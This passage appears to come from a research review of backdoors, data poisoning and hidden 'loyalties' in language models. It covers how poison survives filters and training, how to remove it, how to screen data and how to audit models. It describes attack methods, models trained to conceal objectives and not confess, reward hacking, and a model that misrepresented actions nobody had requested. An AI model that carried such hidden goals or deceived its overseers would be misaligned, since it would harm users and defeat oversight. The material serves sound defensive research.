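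In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could link German to either. Clarke and colleagues argue that training favours the task, because it is a larger feature of the text and a smaller change to the model is enough. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve the number task, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without the hidden influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They capture this in a simple regression model:

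L = 1 / (1 + c / n_p + c / (a + q × n_c))

L is the strength of the backdoor from 0 to 1, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76.

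The effect appeared only under certain conditions:

- The poisoned prompts need a feature that the clean ones lack. Removing all names reduced German answers to zero in every one of nine settings.
- The clean data has to resemble the poisoned task. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions also reduced the rate to zero, though replacing half of them only weakened it.
- There must be enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.
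- The optimiser matters. A simpler method than the usual one produced no German answers to Michael.

With enough poison, clean data may be unnecessary. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking that came with an instruction to do whatever passed the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that a model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it. When the training data contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate peaked at 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed at 4.5%.

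These results don't contradict Zhan and colleagues', because Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples in one training run instead of adding clean training afterwards. They used small models and purpose-built data. In practice, a developer might test a supplier's dataset by training on it alone, see no effect, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by combining it with similar data from elsewhere.

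### Would a broad loyalty last as long?

Ordinary training is more likely to affect a broad loyalty than a rare trigger. If a developer runs reinforcement learning on 105,000 prompts, as the Olmo team did, a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts would probably never appear. A loyalty that influenced one task in a hundred would appear about 1,050 times, and the grader could penalise it each time.

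Later training with a grader would weaken a hidden loyalty only if serving the principal lowered the model's score. An assistant that favours one insurer when two offers are equally good may earn the same reward as a fair one, in which case training would not correct the bias. A loyalty that made the model sabotage its work would lose more reward and should be easier to train away. This reasoning follows from how the training works, but the experiments above did not test it on a broad loyalty.

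A capable model might also protect its loyalty by giving the answers that are rewarded during training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* calls this training-gaming and notes that people have read *Sleeper Agents* as some evidence that it could happen. That evidence is indirect, because a model that repeats a phrase after a trigger needs no plan to survive clean training, which never includes the trigger. Højmark and colleagues' versions of o3 adjusted their behaviour to what they believed a grader wanted, which is one of the abilities such a plan would require. But those models had no planted loyalty to protect, so the idea that a loyal model would resist retraining remains an inference.

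### Removing a backdoor

A defender who has identified the trigger can train the model to ignore it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy of the poisoned model receives a prompt without the trigger, and a second copy learns to make the same predictions when the trigger is added. The defender needs neither a clean model nor correct answers.

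Most other methods don't use the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared six such methods on Llama-3.1-8B models that answered harmful requests when triggered by an odd string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table shows the percentage of 99 triggered requests that the model did not refuse.

| Defence | Odd string | Style | Sentence structure |
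|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| Pruning | 74.7 | 91.9 | 70.7 |
| Lower numerical precision | 82.8 | 87.9 | 68.7 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Decoy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Pruning, which here set the smallest half of the fine-tuned weights to zero, had little effect. BEEAR, an earlier removal method, worked better but could make the model much less helpful. In the odd-string case, it cut the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The decoy method raised it slightly, to 5.44.

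#### Training decoys in and out

The defender plants a decoy, which is a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond safely to that trigger. Iwahana and colleagues found that this also removes the unknown backdoor because different triggers for the same harm change the model's internal activity in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types.

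The defender needs to know what kind of harm to look for, but not the trigger. A decoy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to differ from likely decoys.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can sometimes disable others that produce different behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped it from switching to French. Removing the backdoor for capitals or the one for lower case did the same. The same amount of clean training without triggers had no effect.

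Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. The removal of one backdoor spread to a second when it changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way as removing the second directly would have. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

The method has also worked on agents that use software tools, but with less predictable results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B. Planting a decoy alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the decoy's behaviour. Training the decoy out then reduced the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

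Backdoors were harder to remove when several were planted together, and a decoy alone then erased only about 36%. Even when removal stopped the attack, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers. These traces, along with the backdoors that returned after pirate training, suggest that a defender should test a model again after any further training.

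#### Changing the weights directly

Other methods try to find the part of the model responsible for a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports that disabling the responsible components removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. The backdoors were in adapters, small sets of weights added during fine-tuning, which were designed so that only a few components were active at once. A developer could not count on an attacker's model having this structure.

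*Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and poisoned models, identifies what their differences have in common, and suppresses similar changes in a suspect model. The method has little effect on clean models, which matters because a developer would have to treat many of them to catch one poisoned model. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. Merging also weakened the poisoned judges in Tong and colleagues' tests.

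The Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, November 2026) described three further ways to disable unknown backdoors. One finds the directions in an adapter's weights that carry the hidden command's influence and removes them without retraining, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds extra processing blocks before fine-tuning and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests on four model families, this lowered attack success from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This second method works only for a developer who controls the fine-tuning, so it would not help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

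The last of the three is Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), whose method requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each and compares them with control copies. Components that change in the same way across the poisoned copies probably help turn triggers into bad behaviour. The defender suppresses those components in the suspect model and then trains it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its performance. Antipov reports that the method worked on backdoors that altered answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code.

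#### From backdoors to loyalties

None of these removal experiments involved a secret loyalty. In January 2026, Forethought proposed testing whether a developer could remove a password-triggered loyalty by training in ten other passwords and then training those ten out. The decoy experiments support the idea for simple behaviours in small models. Forethought also suggested training in a master password that overrides the others and always keeping it in the deployed model's instructions, so that the unknown password would have no effect.

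Decoys work best when they cause the same kind of harm as the real backdoor, so a developer might need decoy loyalties to the most likely principals. Banerjee's shortest list would require about 25 decoys. But a loyalty that is always active has no password for the model to learn to ignore. The defender would have to train against the loyal behaviour itself, and would first need examples of it.

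## Screening data and feedback before training

Deleting a poisoned example before training is much easier than removing a backdoor from a finished model, but the developer has to find the example first. Simple filters catch crude attacks, which leave odd text in the data. They often miss poisoned data that looks ordinary, and the developer then has to study how the data affects a model.

### Duplicate and anomaly filters

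An attacker who repeats a trigger or a planted answer leaves a statistical trace. A developer can search for near-identical examples, or for words that are much more common in a new dataset than in a trusted one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-frequency filter on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

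Filters of this kind work less well when the trigger is not a strange word. ONION, an older defence, deletes words that make a sentence less predictable to a language model. In one test in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ONION cut the success rate of an odd-word backdoor from 84.6% to 5.9%. When the trigger was a Biblical writing style, the rate fell only from 99.0% to 92.6%, and ONION also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary questions.

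Zhao and colleagues' own filter examines how each example would change the model. It computes the gradient for the model's output layer, splits it into separate directions and measures how evenly the sixteen strongest share the total:

spread = −sum of (p_j × log p_j) / log 16

Here p_j is the share of direction j. The spread is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and 1 if all sixteen contribute equally. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it to link the trigger to the planted answer, which spreads the gradient more widely. The filter looks for two groups of scores and discards the examples in the higher group.

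With about 10% of the data poisoned, the filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and Llama-2-7B did not learn the backdoor from the remaining data. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, the filter could check 100,000 examples in about 33 to 83 minutes. The published scores imply that it also discarded 8% to 10% of the clean examples in one dataset. Every attack in these tests taught the model to add the same misleading sentence, so it is unclear whether the filter would find examples that teach a loyalty the model expresses in many different ways.

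### Language models that read the data

A language model can also check whether each example teaches something harmful. When Lamerton and Roger used one on their secret-loyalty data, its flags became less reliable as poisoned examples became rarer.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and the monitor catches 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean examples:

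poisoned examples flagged = 200 × 0.90 = 180

clean examples flagged = 99,800 × 0.01 = 998

share of flags that are correct = 180 / 1,178 = 15%

One person spending two minutes on each could read all 1,178 flagged examples in about 39 hours. A real monitor may raise more false alarms. The language model that Draganov and colleagues used flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate there would be nearly 7,800 false alarms, only about 2% of the flags would be correct, and reading all the flagged examples would take more than 260 hours.

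A second monitor with the same error rates as the first would leave 162 correct flags and only about 10 false ones if their mistakes were independent. But two language models reading the same text probably share many mistakes.

Discovering an attack takes less work than removing all of it. Someone who read 20 of the 1,178 flagged examples, chosen at random, would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, although they would still have to recognise it. Deleting every flagged example would still leave the 20 poisoned examples that the monitor missed.

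Those 20 might be too few to matter. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found that a backdoor became reliable at about 50 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples. But if the attacker had submitted 1,000 poisoned examples, the same monitor would miss about 100.

The answers in Tan and colleagues' poisoned examples contained nothing harmful, so a filter that checked only answers would have found little. The prompts contained harmful requests, so a monitor that reads both prompts and answers has a better chance of catching such examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which data passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

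### Why clean-looking data can carry a trait

#### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model that never sees the instruction learns to imitate the remaining lists, and afterwards it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

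Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals. Reading the data wouldn't reveal the preference, because the lists contain nothing about cats. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and when a student with the same weights learns to reproduce that change, its preference for cats can also grow stronger.

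This explanation suggests that the teacher and student need to be closely related. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect almost disappeared when Qwen learned from lists written by GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models and found that the trait can pass between unrelated models, though much more weakly. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase in those cases.

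| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when tested without one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

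Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on a trait dependably. Other results suggest that adjusting the training settings could make it more dependable. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work by Feng that found the effect at every adapter size once the other training settings were suitable.

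Scrambling the data helps only sometimes. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number, between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and between 5% and 36% in another. Using a teacher from a different model family looks like a better precaution, although it doesn't eliminate the risk.

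A text filter has even less to examine in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next word. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently than imitation did. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000. As with the AI judges that Kim and Choi studied, a developer would have to examine the teacher as well as the text.

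An attacker may be able to bias a dataset without writing any examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a biased teacher. Every example in the resulting dataset could be genuine, and the bias would come from the selection.

#### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues used ordinary instructions, such as requests to explain a term or rewrite a sentence, instead of lists of numbers. A teacher model told to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers, and the team removed those that visibly referred to the target. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Associations between wording and subject that many models learn in pretraining may transmit the preference, but the team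 has not identified what does.

None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. One of these filters, a language model given the target and details of how the attack worked, flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of them, no more than such filters flag in clean data. Another defence used a language model to paraphrase every answer.

The table shows how often, in per cent, two students named the exact target when asked 50 questions about their favourites. In the control, the team removed 10% of the examples at random. Students trained on clean data scored close to zero.

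| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, informed monitor | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | Mini, control | Mini, informed monitor | Mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The average of the eight results fell from 58% to 51% with the monitor and to 36% with paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which is fair for the monitor, but the reduction from paraphrasing was substantial. Even so, paraphrasing left most of the preferences in place, and the UK result for GPT-4.1 Mini went up.

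The team also trained a classifier on poisoned examples from the same four datasets, an advantage that a real defender would not have. The classifier picked the correct category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the examples it flagged stopped the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

The attack needs control over a large part of the data. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When the team mixed in clean examples, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The backdoors for which a fixed number was enough were different in this respect. A vendor who supplied an entire fine-tuning dataset could use such an attack, but an annotator who contributed a few hundred examples probably could not.

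Results also varied between models. Data favouring Reagan had a 96% success rate in Qwen3-14B but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B. The tests measured stated favourites, and stating a favourite is very different from acting for a principal. But the team also created a conditional version, in which a preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean, and neither the informed monitor nor paraphrasing reliably stopped it.

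#### Inductive backdoors

In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from its background knowledge. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an example from Betley and colleagues' December 2025 paper. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film. A filter for malevolent goals would not have flagged the training examples, because they described benevolent ones.

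The model must have already learned the story, and the examples must point to it clearly enough. This can help a defender who looks at many examples together. The experiment that gave a model Hitler's persona used 90 individually harmless facts, such as a liking for Wagner. Draganov and colleagues' informed monitor caught every poisoned example in that dataset and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the clean ones. It also caught every poisoned example in another of Betley and colleagues' datasets, about Israeli dishes, where a word-frequency filter caught none.

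However, the monitor had a description of each attack. Without one, a monitor reading a single answer about Wagner would have no reason to flag it. Betley and colleagues warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such generalisation.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Training-data attribution estimates which examples make a particular behaviour more likely. One common approximation multiplies two gradients, much as Zhan and colleagues did to predict whether clean training would weaken a backdoor:

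influence of example i ≈ η × (G_i · G_t)

G_i is the gradient for the training example, G_t is the gradient for an answer that shows the suspicious behaviour, and η is the size of the training step. A positive product means that training on the example makes the answer more likely. The developer ranks the examples by influence and reads the highest-ranked ones.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) explains that unsafe examples should stand out because they have an unusually strong influence on unsafe answers. Estimating this influence, known as attribution, takes a lot of computing power on large models, although comparing gradients takes less than most alternatives. To test such methods, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) plants known bad examples and checks whether the methods rank them near the top. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*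 (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

The developer also has to supply an example of the behaviour, which is easy after an incident but difficult for a backdoor nobody has triggered. The developer could write answers favouring each of Banerjee's 25 likely principals and look for data that pushes the model towards them. This is only a proposal, and it could fail if the data teaches the loyalty only when an unknown trigger is present.

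Preference data allows a broader search, because the developer can compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. If a feature appears more often in preferred answers, training will probably strengthen it.

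They tested this on Dolci, the preference data released with Olmo 3, by training Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% when made for particular kinds of prompt. The method also found pairs that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, though there is no sign that anyone planted them. The model did become less safe after DPO.

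The lower figure is more relevant to backdoors, which affect only certain prompts. Bhalla and colleagues explain that a group of similar prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. A deliberate attack can be about as small, like the 0.2% in the monitor example.

Once a developer has identified an unwanted trait, they can change the training instead of deleting data. Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in both SFT and DPO to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Changing the training, for instance by subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, greatly reduced the traits. Deleting individual words worked less well for broad traits. In each case, the team already knew which trait to suppress.

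### Training with and without a source

A developer who suspects one supplier can train two copies of a model with the same settings, leaving that supplier's data out of one of them. If only the copy with the supplier's data favours a certain company, that data is the likely cause. This works even when every example looks harmless. The developer has to keep the rest of the data in both runs, because poisoned data may have almost no effect on its own, as Clarke and colleagues found.

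Testing 20 suppliers separately would take 21 training runs, including one with all the data. If only one supplier is compromised, the developer can test half of them together and keep dividing the suspicious group, which takes about five rounds. This method could miss an effect that depends on data from two suppliers. Full-scale runs would still be expensive, since Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on one round of reinforcement learning. Smaller models cost less to train but may react differently to the same poison, as Fu and colleagues found.

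The two copies will also look identical if the tests never trigger the planted behaviour, but comparing their internal activity may help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on 6,000 examples with varying shares of incorrect answers. An internal feature associated with misalignment became active when 5% of the data was incorrect, but the models' answers did not show misalignment until the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. The data in that experiment was openly incorrect, and it is not yet known whether a secret loyalty would produce such an early sign.

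### Checking human feedback

Rando and Tramèr did not test their proposal to have one person write each prompt and another rank the answers. They note that Anthropic's team had not explored it either, because a single annotator per prompt already gave good results.

Overlapping labels would let honest annotators outvote a dishonest one. If three people chosen at random label each pair, and attackers make up a share s of the annotators, the attackers have a majority on this share of pairs:

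3s² − 2s³

Attackers who controlled 5% of the annotators would control about 0.7% of the pairs. The developer would either pay for three times as many labels or collect a third as many pairs.

Having several annotators label the same pairs can also expose the attacker. Suppose honest annotators agree with one another 75% of the time, and one of 50 annotators reverses 212 of their 850 labels, enough to mislead Rando and Tramèr's reward model. That annotator's agreement with the others would fall to about 62.5%, a much larger drop than chance would explain. An honest annotator with unusual judgments might also disagree often, so the developer would have to read some of the disputed pairs.

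Limiting each contributor's share of the data forces an attacker to recruit more people or create more accounts. Limiting only their share of the whole dataset is not enough, because Rando and Tramèr's attacker supplied just 0.5% of the pairs but every pair containing the trigger. A better rule might also flag any unusual word, topic or style for which one contributor supplied most of the labels. These limits would not stop someone who could edit the vendor's database.

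Robust reward modelling tries to reduce the effect of false labels during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds an adjustment, d, for each pair to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + d)

Training penalizes every adjustment, so most stay at zero. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model can receive a large adjustment, which treats it as an outlier. If the penalty is λ per point of adjustment, no label can push the score gap by more than λ. With λ at 0.3, the false label in the earlier example would push the gap by 0.3 instead of 0.95.

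This should help against scattered mistakes but may not stop a backdoor, because the reward model can avoid the penalty by learning the trigger as a new rule. Fu and colleagues tested a noise-tolerant version of DPO, and it did little against their attack.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) recommends using separate data to train the reward model and to fine-tune the language model. Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments give this some indirect support, since the backdoor survived only if they had poisoned both stages. But separating the datasets offers little protection if the same supplier provides both.

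### Checking judges

The following checks are proposals, but earlier experiments suggest how well they might work. A developer could use judges from several model families, because Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different families. The developer could also have each judge's instructions written independently, because voting barely helped when Ding and colleagues gave three judges the same altered rubric.

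The developer could freeze the judge's weights and instructions during a run and give every change a version number. A reviewer would then know what had changed and could later use a tamper-proof log to confirm which version was in use. Before approving a rubric, the reviewer should test it on conversations its author has never seen, because Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics did well on the benchmark used to select them.

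Paired runs like Kim and Choi's can measure a judge's effect on the finished model. The developer trains two otherwise identical students under different judges and compares how they treat likely principals. Detecting a small bias requires many pairs of runs, and if both judges share a bias, the comparison will not reveal it.

### Checking verifiers

Testing a verifier on deliberately wrong answers can reveal whether it accepts too much. If a flaw makes it accept 1% of wrong answers, testing 300 of them has about a 95% chance of exposing the flaw. The answers should vary in format, language and wording. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, so a test using only wrong numbers without that word would have missed the problem. Including correct answers in unusual formats can also show what the verifier wrongly rejects.

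Code review could catch an added rule of that kind, because the program and its tests are readable. Reviewers should check deletions as carefully as additions, in case someone has removed a test. They also need to solve a sample of the problems themselves to find false entries in the answer key, though a false entry may be an honest mistake.

Some attacks leave the verifier intact. Guo and colleagues' verifier would have passed all these checks because the poison was in the prompts. However, someone who read the attempts that earned full reward could have noticed harmful text beside the solution to a mathematics problem. A developer can read such attempts in a short trial run before the main training, looking mainly for phrases or actions that are much more common in rewarded attempts than in failed ones.

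## Auditing the trained model

Filters can miss poisoned data, and a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't see the training data. In both cases, an auditor has to examine the model itself, possibly without knowing the trigger, the planted behaviour or the principal. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also uses its weights or internal activity.

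### How each piece of knowledge narrows the search

A black-box auditor who knows nothing about a model's possible hidden loyalty can only try many prompts and read the answers. If the loyalty activates on one prompt in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of activating it at least once, and might then have to notice a single slanted answer among 30,000. Knowing any of the following makes the search easier.

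| What the auditor knows | What this makes possible | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | A program can search for inputs that produce it | There are far too many possible inputs to try them all |
| The trigger or activation condition | The auditor can create the situation and watch the model | A subtle slant may look like an ordinary answer |
| The principal | The auditor can compare how the model treats the principal and similar people | The loyalty may need a situation nobody has thought of |
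| An earlier version of the model | The auditor can examine only what changed | Ordinary training changes the model too |

### Blind audits by people and by agents

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, partly with documents describing the behaviour, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access audited the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The successful methods included searching the training data, running behavioural tests and examining the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

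The result shows that auditors can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it comes from only four teams auditing one model. That model's objective of pleasing reward models probably affected many ordinary answers, which gave auditors more to notice than a narrow loyalty would.

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or KTO, which also penalises confessions.

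The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of every audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
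| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques, and they worked because a second model wrote varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than chat. The agent often didn't use the techniques at all, and it never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

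White-box tools helped the auditing agent with some models. For models trained on documents and taught through SFT not to confess, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. When KTO was used instead of SFT, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. Steering models toward honesty hurt the audits because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

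The training method for a flawed model affected audit success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which was trained with documents and SFT, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which was trained with conversations and KTO. An attacker would probably use example conversations and could also train the model not to confess, so the lower figure may be the better estimate of how often an audit would succeed on an attacker's model.

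One of the 14 behaviours resembles a loyalty with an activation condition. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. Another tool had the model write users' messages. Because the model had learned from conversations with people who said they worked at Anthropic, it invented similar users, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff of different laboratories. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, both trained with SFT not to confess. Having a model write users' messages can thus expose its activation condition to an auditor who does not know what to ask about.

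These success rates overstate the agent's practical value in some respects. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. A developer would also have to investigate ten guesses per audit. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the models, including two of those that favoured Russia. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might use the tools better.

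### Petri and automated interviews

Petri, the automated auditor that Lamerton and Roger used, only needs to exchange messages with the model being audited. A person writes a short description of a scenario. An auditor model acts it out over many turns, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. A person then reads the transcripts and scores.

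Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 scenarios. Anthropic ran each scenario once with each of two auditor models, for a total of 362 conversations per audited model. Three judges scored each conversation. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, usually by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it. This is concerning, but a general tendency to deceive doesn't show that a model has a hidden loyalty.

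Petri finds behaviors that its scenarios are likely to provoke. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested a model that deferred to users, the auditing agent identified the behavior in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's summaries and 17 with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 audits with Petri and 60 without it. Many of the standard scenarios give the model a chance to commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting, and the agent spent its time on ideas from those transcripts instead of exploring on its own.

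An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would have to write scenarios in which the principal had something to gain. Petri can vary these scenarios in many ways, but a model that acts on its loyalty only when given a password will behave normally in every scenario that doesn't include the password.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Some backdoored models can be made to disclose their own triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner, which its developers call "The Trigger in the Haystack", that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works in three steps:

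1. The scanner gives the model the formatting markers that normally begin a conversation, which can cause it to reproduce memorised training text. Backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in this text.
3. It inserts each fragment into ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random if the backdoor has a fixed answer.

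The output is a ranked list of possible triggers for an auditor to test. A listed trigger doesn't have to be complete, because part of one often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

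The scanner is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied behaviour. For backdoors that produced insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of this in their own backdoored model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, so it may memorise even less of the attacker's text. Kwon has pointed out, about similar methods, that a broad loyalty has no fixed trigger to recover.

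### Reading internal activity

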